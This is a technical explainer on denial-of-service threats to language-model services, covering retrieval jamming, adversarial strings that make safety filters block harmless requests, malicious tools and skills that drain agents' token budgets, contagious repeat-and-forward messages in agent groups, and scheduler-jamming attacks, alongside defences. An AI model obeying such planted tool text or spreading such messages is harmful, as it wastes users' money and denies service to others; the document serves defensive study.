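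| Defence | Plain instruction | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40–70% | 25–35% |
| StruQ | 10–25% | 25–65% |
| SecAlign | 0–10% | 5–15% |

StruQ helped against plain instructions but apparently made the optimised attack more effective. SecAlign worked against both, though it may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions.

Rewording each question before the search cut jamming to between 2% and 16%. It also stopped the system from answering 5% to 14% of questions it had answered before, while 6% to 10% gained an answer. Retrieving ten documents instead of five helped less, reducing jamming from 66% to 51% on one model and from 39% to 26% on another.

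The provider can also limit each author to one of the five retrieved documents and reserve some places for pages written by its staff. This prevents an attacker from filling all five places, but one planted document may be enough to cause a refusal. When a refusal occurs, the system can split the documents into two groups and ask again with each group. A single planted document can be in only one group, so the other may still produce an answer. If 5% of questions end in a refusal, this adds 10% to the number of model calls. The provider would have to test how often half the documents are enough for a good answer.

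### Safety filters that block legitimate users

A safety filter may reject harmless requests if someone has poisoned its training data, but an attacker can also cause false alarms in a filter that nobody has tampered with. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) demonstrates such an attack. In its main scenario, the attacker inserts a short string into the template that a user's software adds to every request, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or offering a tampered template for download. The filter then classifies every request as unsafe.

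Attackers with access to the weights of Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, used strings of about 40 characters to make it block 98.8% of harmless requests. Banning a list of toxic words made the strings slightly longer, but the filter still blocked 97.6% of requests, so a word list is a poor way to find them. Attackers who could only send queries got 85% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3, 53% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Llama Guard became more vulnerable with each version, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to false alarms that attackers deliberately cause.

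In tests with two existing jailbreak defences in place, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. For a service with ten million messages a day, that would mean about a million false alarms daily.

Removing the string from the template is easier. Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many failed requests to inspect the pipeline by hand. The provider could automate part of this by rebuilding each blocked request with a clean copy of the template and running the filter again. If the rebuilt request passes, the service can answer it and warn the subscriber about the template. The filter should also check incoming messages one at a time, so that a single hostile message can't block a summary of fifty.

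An attacker can also slow the filter down. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that makes the filters guarding agents reason at great length. The attack increased latency up to 148-fold and paralysed filters that several agents shared. At that maximum, a check that normally takes 0.2 seconds would take about half a minute. The filter needs its own output cap and time limit, and the provider has to decide what happens when time runs out. Letting the request through gives attackers a way around the filter, while blocking it lets the denial of service succeed. For an e-mail assistant, a reasonable compromise is to keep summarising but hold back actions, such as sending mail, until a check succeeds.

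### Why a limit on each call does not limit an agent

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The provider's agent might search the mailbox, check a calendar and draft a reply. If each call can produce up to M tokens, n calls can produce up to nM, so the total is unbounded unless n is limited.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, attacked agents by changing only the text that a tool shows them. An agent then had to call the tool several times, with long, pointless arguments, before it received the result. Each call was capped at 16,384 tokens, but Llama 3.3 used an average of 81,830 tokens per question, about five times the cap. It still completed 96.2% of tasks, compared with 98.1% normally, so a check on final answers would have missed the attack. The largest increase in token use was 658-fold,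 on a model that normally needed only 87 tokens.

Attackers can run up large costs even without long outputs. Agents commonly keep every tool result in their history and send the whole history to the model with each new call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the growth. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each result adds T, then N calls process

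N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

input tokens. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls process 65,000 tokens and forty calls process 860,000. The model may write only a few words each time, so an output cap never applies.

In the paper's tests, attacked sessions cost up to $3.40, while the most expensive normal session cost 2.5 cents. The paper's headline figure of 14,293 times is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call, and this ratio also rises in harmless sessions. When attacked and normal sessions both ran for four turns, the simplest attack added only 25% to 31% to the cost. Most of the added cost in the expensive sessions probably came from keeping the agent running.

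Deleting old results would stop this growth, but agents often need them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases after deletion. When a fixed program replaced old results with short summaries, they succeeded in 10 of 12 with one company's model and 11 of 12 with another's.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They added a malicious skill (a package of instructions and code) that demanded several rounds of fake verification before returning the requested data. Input rose to between 2.7 and 16.4 times the normal amount on three commercial models. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 218,697 tokens and wrote only 1,273. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a script to do the tedious part and still used almost three times its normal input. In the hardest setting, Claude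 Sonnet 4.6 used about a dollar's worth of tokens, more than five times the normal amount, and never returned the result.

### Loops and chain reactions

Agents can also get stuck without an attacker. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed that 47 of them contained a total of 68 loops with no effective limit. The most common causes were retries after an error, repeated tool calls and conversations between agents. The true number is probably higher, because the scan finds only loops that are visible in the code. AgentDoS, a project that Zhang and colleagues cite, used automated test inputs to look for a wider range of flaws in 20 agents and found 36 flaws across 16 of them.

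Most agent frameworks already offer a turn limit, but developers may omit it or put it in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues stress that the limit has to cover the whole repeated path. If an agent may take ten turns per attempt and the surrounding program retries whenever the answer fails a check, the total number of turns is still unlimited.

An attack on one agent can spread through a group. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) sent one agent a message that made it repeat the message and pass it on to its neighbours. In groups of ten agents, this blocked between 30% and 92% of them, depending on the model and framework. In star-shaped networks, where one agent is linked to all the others, it blocked more than 90% and peaked after about four turns. A language model monitoring the conversation for safety problems caught fewer than a quarter of the attacks, presumably because a request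 to repeat something looks harmless. The attack messages also had almost the same perplexity as normal ones. The models tested are now old, and a simpler attack sometimes worked better. In one group of five agents, CORBA blocked 22%, while a crude instruction to repeat the last action blocked 74%.

Suppose each message prompts two more. The first round has 2 messages, the second has 4, and the tenth has 1,024, for a total of 2,046 over the ten rounds. With a shared budget of 50 messages for the task, the first four rounds use 30 and the process stops during the fifth. This works only if all the agents draw on the same counter, because if each new agent gets its own allowance of 50, the total is again unlimited.

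### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Where it helps | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Injected instructions; some versions also stop optimised text | False alarms and accidental loops | Fine-tuning; the model may ignore valid instructions |
| Source limits in retrieval | Many documents from one attacker | One well-made document | Some useful documents drop out |
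| Second path after a refusal | Jamming and false alarms | Loops | Extra calls for each refusal |
| Budget for the whole task | Any loop, whatever its cause | Prompt refusals | Long legitimate tasks may stop early |
| Duplicate-call detection | Simple retry loops | Calls that change slightly each time | Interrupts legitimate repeated checks |
| Human restart | Cases that automatic measures can't resolve | Problems nobody notices | Staff time and delay |

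The first defense for agents should be a task budget, because it limits overuse without identifying its cause. The budget should cover calls, tokens and money, and the program that runs the agent should enforce it before each new call. Zhang and colleagues combined limits on prompt size, growth between calls, number of calls and total spending. In replays, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks. In a live test, they blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 normal four-step tasks finish. However, the attacks did not adapt to the limits. A task that runs out of budget also stays unfinished.

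The provider should build these limits, including the budget, into its own program rather than rely on outside tools. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 public code repositories for tool servers and their connections and found a safeguard in only 17, just one of which limited cost. A tool server also usually has no record of what the agent spends elsewhere.

Because legitimate tasks vary in length, the program could start with a small budget and extend it after real progress, such as a saved draft or a passed test. It shouldn't count a tool's report of more results as progress, because some of the attacks kept agents going by offering another page. These attacks also evade a detector that looks for identical calls, since the page number changes each time. Duplicate detection is therefore more useful as an early alarm than as the only limit.

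When the budget runs out, the agent should save its work and show a person what it has done, what it has spent and its last few calls. A restart has to leave out the text that caused the loop, or the agent will read it and loop again. In a group of agents, someone also has to clear the waiting messages. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey of resource threats that agents such as OpenClaw may leave background processes running with no clear end, so the stop command must end those too.

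### Signs in the logs

Like overall accuracy, an overall refusal rate can hide a problem that affects few people. Suppose the help assistant gets 100,000 questions a day and normally refuses 2,000 of them, or 2%. If 200 of the questions concern refunds, about 4 of those would normally be refused. An attacker who jams one refund question that 30 people ask raises the overall count to about 2,030, which is well within its normal variation. But refusals about refunds rise from 4 to about 33, which is very unlikely to be chance. The provider should therefore count refusals by topic and by customer. It should also record which documents and template the system used for each request, so that it can check any that keep appearing in refused requests.

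For agents, the log should record each tool's name and arguments, the input and output tokens of each call, and the last verified progress. Arguments that repeat, or that change only in a page or step number, suggest a loop. If the input grows with every call while the draft stays the same, the agent is using tokens without making progress. Engineers need these records even when users report no problem. Dong, Lu and colleagues point out that a terminal may show only brief progress messages, and that a scheduled task may show nothing while it runs.

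## Sharing serving capacity under hostile load

A task budget limits what one agent can waste. But subscribers share the same servers, so one subscriber's compute-heavy requests can delay another's request, even if it needs little computation.

### How a few slow requests delay everyone

Suppose a single server handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival, and they arrive at random moments. The average wait before a request starts is

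W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of requests arriving per second, S is the time one request takes, and E[S²] is the average of its square. The utilisation, ρ = λE[S], is the share of time the server is busy. If a request arrives every 2 seconds on average and each takes 1 second, λ and ρ are both 0.5 and the average wait is 0.5 seconds.

If 1% of the requests instead take 30 seconds, the average work per request rises by only 29%, but the average wait rises to about 7.0 seconds, 14 times as long. The server spends 15% of its time on the slow requests, so 15% of new requests arrive during one of them and wait another 15 seconds on average for it to finish. More requests then queue up behind those. If the server cuts off every request at 5 seconds, the average wait falls to about 0.65 seconds. Without that limit, the queue would keep growing once about 3.5% of requests were slow.

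*A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (2024) applies this formula to language models by setting S = an + c, where n is the number of output tokens and a and c are constants. A provider can use it to calculate how much a lower cap on output tokens would shorten the wait, and compare that with the number of answers the cap would cut off.

### What batching and shared memory change

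Modern servers don't follow the formula because they work on many requests at once. In continuous batching, the server generates the next token for every running request in a single step, and when one answer ends, a waiting request takes its place. A long answer therefore occupies one place in the batch instead of the whole server.

This protects other users surprisingly well. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. When 50% to 75% of requests were attacks that provoke very long answers, normal users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer, because the graphics card has to read the key-value cache of every running request at each step.

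The protection depends on having enough free memory for these caches. For a prompt of l tokens and an answer of o tokens, Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, define the load as

l·o + (o + o²)/2

A request's load is the number of tokens it holds in memory, added up over all the steps of its answer. If the average load multiplied by the number of arrivals per step exceeds the memory M, waits provably grow without limit, whatever the scheduler does.

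The short and long answers compared earlier, which have 200 and 20,000 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt, have loads of about 220,000 and 220 million. The card in that example has room for 312,500 tokens, so at 50 steps a second its memory could sustain at most 71 short requests per second. If 1% of requests have the long answer, the maximum falls to about 6.5 requests per second. Capping output at 1,000 tokens would raise it to 67.

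### From the network to the model

A provider can reject or delay hostile work at several points. Each measure can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong.

| Layer | What it stops | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Network flood protection | Traffic that would fill the connection | People who share an address or network with attackers |
| Authentication | Anonymous requests | Newcomers without the required phone number or payment card |
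| Request and token limits | Heavy use by one account | Companies whose staff share an account; users with long documents |
| Admission control | More work than the memory can hold | Whoever arrives last |
| Fair scheduling | One customer crowding out the rest | Customers with occasional very large jobs |
| Separate pools | Long requests delaying short ones | Users whose pool is full while another stands idle |
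| Load shedding | Collapse of the whole service | Users with long or low-priority requests |
| Smaller fallback model | Complete loss of service | Users whose tasks need the larger model |

Flood protection has to act before the traffic reaches the provider's connection. If attackers send 50 gigabits a second down a 10-gigabit connection, even a perfect filter on the provider's server is useless, because legitimate requests can't reach it. Large network operators have the spare capacity to absorb a flood and pass on the legitimate requests. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to other people's servers with the victim's address as the return address, and those servers send much larger replies to the victim. An operator can easily drop these replies, since a language-model service has no reason to receive them. Blocking by country is a poor substitute, because the replies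 come from wherever the misused servers are.

Authentication lets the provider count usage per customer. The server should check the account before it processes the prompt. The protection depends on how much an attacker must pay for another account, as it did with fake phones in federated learning.

### Limits on requests and on tokens

Many services limit each account's requests per minute. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, tested such limits on a ten-minute workload from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. They treated the requests to each of 27 models as coming from one client. With a limit of 5 requests per minute, response times were short for everyone, but the server processed only 340 tokens a second, compared with 779 without limits. It was rejecting requests even when it had spare capacity. A limit of 30 raised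 throughput to 747 tokens a second, but heavy clients again delayed everyone.

A request limit also ignores the size of each request. At 20 requests a minute and 16,384 output tokens per request, one account can request about 328,000 tokens a minute, while a subscriber who tries to summarise 30 two-line messages within a minute gets an error. A token limit is fairer, but the server doesn't know the length of an answer in advance. If it counts tokens only when an answer ends, an attacker can start a hundred long answers before the tokens from the first are counted.

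The server can avoid this by reserving the maximum number of tokens a request could use before starting it. Suppose an account may use 50,000 tokens a minute. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and an output cap of 4,000 tokens reserves 5,000 of them, and if the answer is only 300 tokens long, the server gives 3,700 back. Clients that set a needlessly high cap will reach the limit early, so the provider has to explain the rule to its customers. It should also keep a limit on the number of requests, since receiving and checking many tiny ones still takes work.

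### Deciding when to accept work

Account limits don't prevent overload when many accounts are busy at once. Admission control instead accepts requests based on the server's state. Dong and Cao's scheduler admits only a limited number of waiting requests at each step, which keeps a burst of arrivals from filling the memory together a few seconds later. If memory runs out anyway, it evicts the requests that started most recently, because they have the least finished work to lose. In simulations, the scheduler produced more tokens and had lower tail latency than common strategies. The best admission rate depends on the traffic, so the provider has to find it by testing.

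The queue needs a limit too. If the service completes 10 requests a second and subscribers give up after 20 seconds, the 201st request in the queue will be answered after its subscriber has given up. It is better to refuse that request immediately and tell the client when to retry. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes a system for work that nobody is waiting for, such as overnight summaries. The system caps how much work it sends to the model and keeps the refused work in a durable queue.

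*Cap-and-Track* points out that a cap can hide overload from other controls. Some programs slow down when latency rises, but a server that immediately refuses excess work keeps its latency low, so these programs continue at full speed. They should track refusals as well as latency.

### Fair scheduling

Sheng and colleagues' solution, the Virtual Token Counter, does not limit any customer while there is spare capacity. It keeps a counter for each customer and adds 1 for every input token and 2 for every output token, since output takes more work. Whenever the batch has room, the server takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest counter.

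When a customer with no waiting requests sends a new one, the scheduler checks their counter against those of the customers already waiting. If their counter is below the lowest of these, the scheduler raises it to that level, so unused capacity doesn't carry over. Otherwise, a customer could stay away for a day, return with a very low counter and monopolise the server.

Sheng and colleagues proved that if two customers both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive differs by at most

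2 · max(w_p · L_input, w_q · M)

where w_p and w_q are the weights of input and output tokens, L_input is the longest allowed prompt and M is the number of tokens that fit in the batch. In most of their tests, M was 10,000, so the difference could never exceed 40,000 weighted tokens, or 20,000 output tokens, however long the two kept sending. In one test, a customer sent 30 requests a minute while another steadily increased its rate to well over half of the server's capacity. The first customer's response time stayed about the same. On the Chatbot Arena workload, the scheduler matched the 779 tokens a second of an unlimited server and roughly halved the largest difference in service. The limit of 5 requests per minute produced an even smaller difference, but only by wasting more than half the capacity.

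The guarantee applies to each account, so an attacker can get a larger share by opening more accounts. If 100 subscribers and 900 fake accounts all have requests waiting, the fake accounts get 90% of the service. Each additional active account also adds up to 40 seconds to the guaranteed maximum wait for a customer with nothing running, at a capacity of 1,000 weighted tokens a second. Typical waits are far shorter, but fair scheduling still needs good account checks to keep out fake accounts. A provider can also give established customers a larger share, since the method allows different weights.

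Later work has questioned whether tokens are the right thing to count. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single measure captures both what customers experience and the hardware resources their requests use, so it keeps a separate counter for each. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) deals with prompts that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. A server can reuse the cache for that text if it handles those requests together. The Virtual Token Counter loses this reuse because it alternates between customers, while a scheduler that looks only for shared text may starve other customers.

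An attacker could exploit the mismatch between token counts and memory use. In the memory example, the long answer had 100 times as many output tokens as the short one but took up 1,000 times as much memory over time, so counting tokens understates its memory use. Sheng and colleagues' method accepts other cost functions, and Dong and Cao's load formula seems a natural choice for a server that runs short of memory before other resources.

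### Pools, shedding and smaller models

Separate pools keep slow requests from delaying fast ones. In the single-server example, moving the 30-second requests to a second server would cut the average wait for the others from 7.0 seconds to 0.49. The slow requests would wait about 2.6 seconds for each other. But the second server would be idle 85% of the time, and the provider must guess which requests will be slow. It can base the guess on prompt length, task or the customer's past use.

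Sorting requests adds a component that can fail. In 2025, Anthropic ran separate servers for very long prompts. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug in August sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, and a routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The misrouted requests still got answers, but of lower quality, so a monitor that checked only for errors and delays could have missed the problem.

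When load exceeds total capacity, a provider must postpone or refuse some requests. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) tested a policy that does this to the longest requests first. In 20 runs, it refused no short requests, postponed most long ones under stress and refused mainly the very longest. A gentler policy that treated all sizes alike refused no requests, but it postponed so many that the amount of useful work completed fell sharply. A harsh uniform policy completed more useful work than the gentle one but refused many more requests. Putting long requests last seems right for an e-mail assistant, where most requests are short. A law firm that mainly sends 200-page contracts would receive nearly all the refusals, so the provider should reserve some capacity for long requests.

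A congested service can refuse fewer requests by doing less work per answer. *BeLLMan* (2025) proposes telling the model to write shorter answers during congestion, and mentions smaller models as an alternative. The model may not follow the instruction, especially when an attacker's prompt requests a long answer, so the instruction can't replace an output cap. Switching to a smaller model is more reliable, provided that model has passed the release tests for the tasks it will take over. But an attacker can then degrade everyone's answers by creating enough load to trigger the switch. The service should notify subscribers when it switches models.

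### Jamming the scheduler

Wang and colleagues then attacked the scheduler. Their attack first fills the shared cache with long answers. By default, vLLM serves its queue strictly in order, so if the first waiting request doesn't fit in memory, smaller ones behind it must wait too. A little extra load then makes the server pause requests it is already running and later repeat or reload their work, which takes far more effort than the attacker put in.

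On one server, the attack raised normal users' average wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds with Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds with Gemma 3 12B. At typical token prices, each attack would have cost less than a dollar. Attacking was about 40% cheaper at busy times, when ordinary traffic had already filled part of the memory.

Attackers did not always need precise timing. On a small DeepSeek model, an older attack that only lengthens the model's reasoning, sent at fixed intervals, raised the wait to 13.29 seconds, compared with 5.31 seconds for one version of the timed attack. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks have only a minor effect on other users. It is safer to assume that anyone who can fill the memory can cause long waits.

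The tested server had no memory quota per customer, and Wang and colleagues explain that several common measures weaken the attack:

- A memory quota for each customer prevents any one of them from filling the cache. It has to cover all of a customer's accounts together.
- An output cap limits how much memory each answer can hold.
- Letting small requests skip ahead, or scheduling fairly, removes most of the blocking. The provider should limit how often others can overtake a large request, or it may never start.
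- Sending tokens in groups instead of one by one hides the small timing differences from which the attacker estimates how full the memory is.

Spreading the model over eight cards instead of two also helped, leaving enough spare memory to defeat an attack of the same strength, but an attacker with a larger budget could fill that memory too. A perplexity filter is little use because the attack works with ordinary prose.

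### Requests that crash the software

An attacker can sometimes stop a server without overloading it. In 2025 and 2026, vLLM's developers fixed several flaws that let a single malformed request stop the server, such as a request with an invalid output format description or an image of unexpected size. NVIDIA also fixed flaws in its Triton serving software that could cause crashes.

A crash ends every answer in the batch, and the server then needs minutes to reload a large model. Automatic retries can crash other copies of the model too. Suppose a service has 20 copies and resends each failed request to another copy up to three times. One malformed request can then crash four copies, and five such requests can stop the whole service.

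Installing updates promptly is the main remedy. The provider should also switch off features it doesn't use and check the format and size of every request in a separate program, so that a failure there leaves the model running. The load balancer should record which requests were running when a copy crashed. If the same request was running before two crashes, the system should quarantine it rather than retry it. Harmless requests from the same batches may be quarantined too, so an engineer needs to test the quarantined requests on an isolated machine.

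### When scaling turns an outage into a bill

Cloud platforms can add servers automatically as load rises. This is useful when the load comes from paying customers, but hostile requests also trigger it. Security engineers call it denial of wallet when an attack leaves the operator paying for the added servers.

Suppose the provider normally rents ten servers at $3 an hour each. An attack that begins at six on Friday evening makes the platform expand to 200 servers. By eight on Monday morning, the bill is $37,200 instead of $1,860, though subscribers may have noticed nothing. For a small company, that bill could do more lasting harm than a weekend without service.

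A spending limit of $5,000 would stop the loss after about eight hours, but it would also shut down the service for everyone until someone raised the limit. An attacker who knows about the limit can try to cause that shutdown. Budget settings on cloud platforms often only send a warning, and they may rely on billing data that is hours old.

Limiting the number of servers works better than limiting only total spending. With a maximum of 30 servers, the weekend costs at most $5,580. The service slows down under attack but stays up, and fair scheduling can give ordinary subscribers most of the remaining capacity. The provider should also add an alarm for the rate of spending and give each customer a separate budget, so that an attack through one customer's stolen key exhausts only that customer's budget. The limit on total spending can then be a last resort, set high enough that an engineer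 has time to respond before the service reaches it.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and soon had far more users. According to its incident log (DeepSeek, 2025), the company began investigating service problems at 9:33 p.m. China time on 27 January. Shortly after midnight it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and restricted new registrations, while existing users could still log in. It marked the incident as resolved on 8 February and gave no details of the attacks.

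Two security companies reported floods of traffic against DeepSeek. NSFocus detected one on each day from 25 to 27 January against the address that developers' programs used, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025). Most were reflection attacks, and they lasted 35 minutes on average. When DeepSeek moved to a new address on 28 January, the attackers followed. XLab dated the first floods to 3 or 4 January and saw the methods escalate on 27 and 28 January, according to *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

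Others suspected that DeepSeek had too few servers. In *DeepSeek Faces Down Attack Upon Launch*, Raywood (2025) quotes the security executive Ilia Kolochenko, who thought the company might have presented an overload of legitimate traffic as an attack. In their survey of resource threats, Zhang and colleagues also blame demand and an underestimate of the computation R1's reasoning would need. Their only source for this is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

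DeepSeek itself provided better evidence of a shortage. In early February it stopped developers from adding credit to their accounts, citing "server resource constraints" in a notice quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. Developers kept access only until their existing balances ran out. The company accepted payments again after nearly three weeks, but The Japan Times (2025) reported that capacity would still be short during the day.

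Both explanations are probably right in part. Two companies observed floods, although one of them, NSFocus, sells protection against such attacks. But the flood NSFocus detected on 27 January began at 6:09 p.m., more than three hours before DeepSeek opened its investigation. Unless it lasted much longer than average, it had ended by then. Half-hour floods also can't explain a shortage that lasted for weeks. Nobody has published traffic figures that would show how much each cause contributed.

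Restricting registrations was a sensible response to either cause, but according to Global Times, newcomers could register only with a Chinese mobile number, which shut out most people abroad.

### Telling an attack from a surge or a fault

| What to check | Attack | Surge | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | Jumps, or stays normal if each is expensive | Rises across many accounts, often after publicity | Normal at first, then rises as clients retry |
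| Work per request | Often unusual, such as many answers at the output cap | Close to normal | Normal, or changes just after an update |
| Who is affected or involved | New accounts, or accounts that behave alike | A broad mix of customers | Everyone on one model version, region or group of servers |
| What happens after a fix | The attacker may change method | Extra capacity solves it | Undoing the change or replacing hardware solves it |

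Retries make a fault look like a flooding attack. If every client tries a failed request three more times, a service that normally gets 1,000 requests a second gets 4,000 as soon as it breaks. Engineers should therefore mark retries and count first attempts separately. Clients should wait longer after each failure and vary the wait randomly so that they don't all retry at once.

The causes also combine. In November 2026, a week of outages at American banks, airlines and Microsoft led many people to suspect AI-driven hacking. Experts interviewed in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) saw no sign of it. Microsoft said a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity had together overwhelmed its servers during recovery. After any such failure, a provider should readmit users gradually.

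Engineers can start to protect the service before they know the cause of an overload. Output caps, fair scheduling and a limited queue help against attacks and surges, and do little harm during a fault. Engineers should wait for evidence before they block particular customers or countries, or tell the public it was an attack.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages of one service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once.

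| Service | Began (UTC) | Recovered (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors until 16:55 | A routing error for the first period |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, measured from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery. OpenAI's routing error lasted only 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google had not acknowledged an incident.

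Nobody has confirmed a common cause. A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible because Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to lease computing power from SpaceXAI. But neither company has said that the Memphis failure affected Claude. OpenAI's outage looks like a separate fault, since it began more than an hour later and had its own explanation.

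Chance alone could occasionally produce such an overlap. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own uptime figures over 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If the two services failed independently, both would be down at once for 0.36% × 0.6% of the time, or just under three minutes in 90 days. An hour-long overlap would then happen about once every five years. It would be somewhat more frequent in practice, because failures probably cluster in working hours, when load is high and engineers release changes.

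### What a second provider protects against

A company that rents its language model can arrange to switch to a second provider. This protects it from faults, floods and capacity shortages that affect only the first. The backup offers much less protection if both providers depend on the same data centre, cloud platform or network, so the company should ask each one where its models run. On 3 September, Claude and Grok were unavailable at the same time for almost three hours, so someone who used Grok as the backup for Claude had neither, whether or not the failures had the same cause.

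Switching also doesn't protect against an attack on the company itself. If hostile subscribers send expensive requests, the company will forward them to the second provider and pay for them there. A document that jams one model may also jam the other. Attackers can also follow a service to its new address, as they did with DeepSeek.

The second provider may not have enough capacity either. If the backup account allows 100 requests a minute and the company normally sends 1,000, nine tenths of the requests will fail straight after the switch. Other customers of the failed provider will be switching to it at the same time. The company can pay monthly for reserved capacity or decide in advance which tasks to continue. It might keep short summaries running and suspend drafting.

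Ticong recommends testing the arrangement by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should be able to finish the same task without requesting new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for engineers. The company should run this test at normal load, since a trial with ten requests won't reveal a limit of 100 requests a minute. It also has to evaluate the backup model on the company's tasks and confirm that it is allowed to send subscribers' mail to a second company. For the most important functions, a small model on the company's own machines could be a third option. It would write worse summaries but keep working if both outside providers failed.
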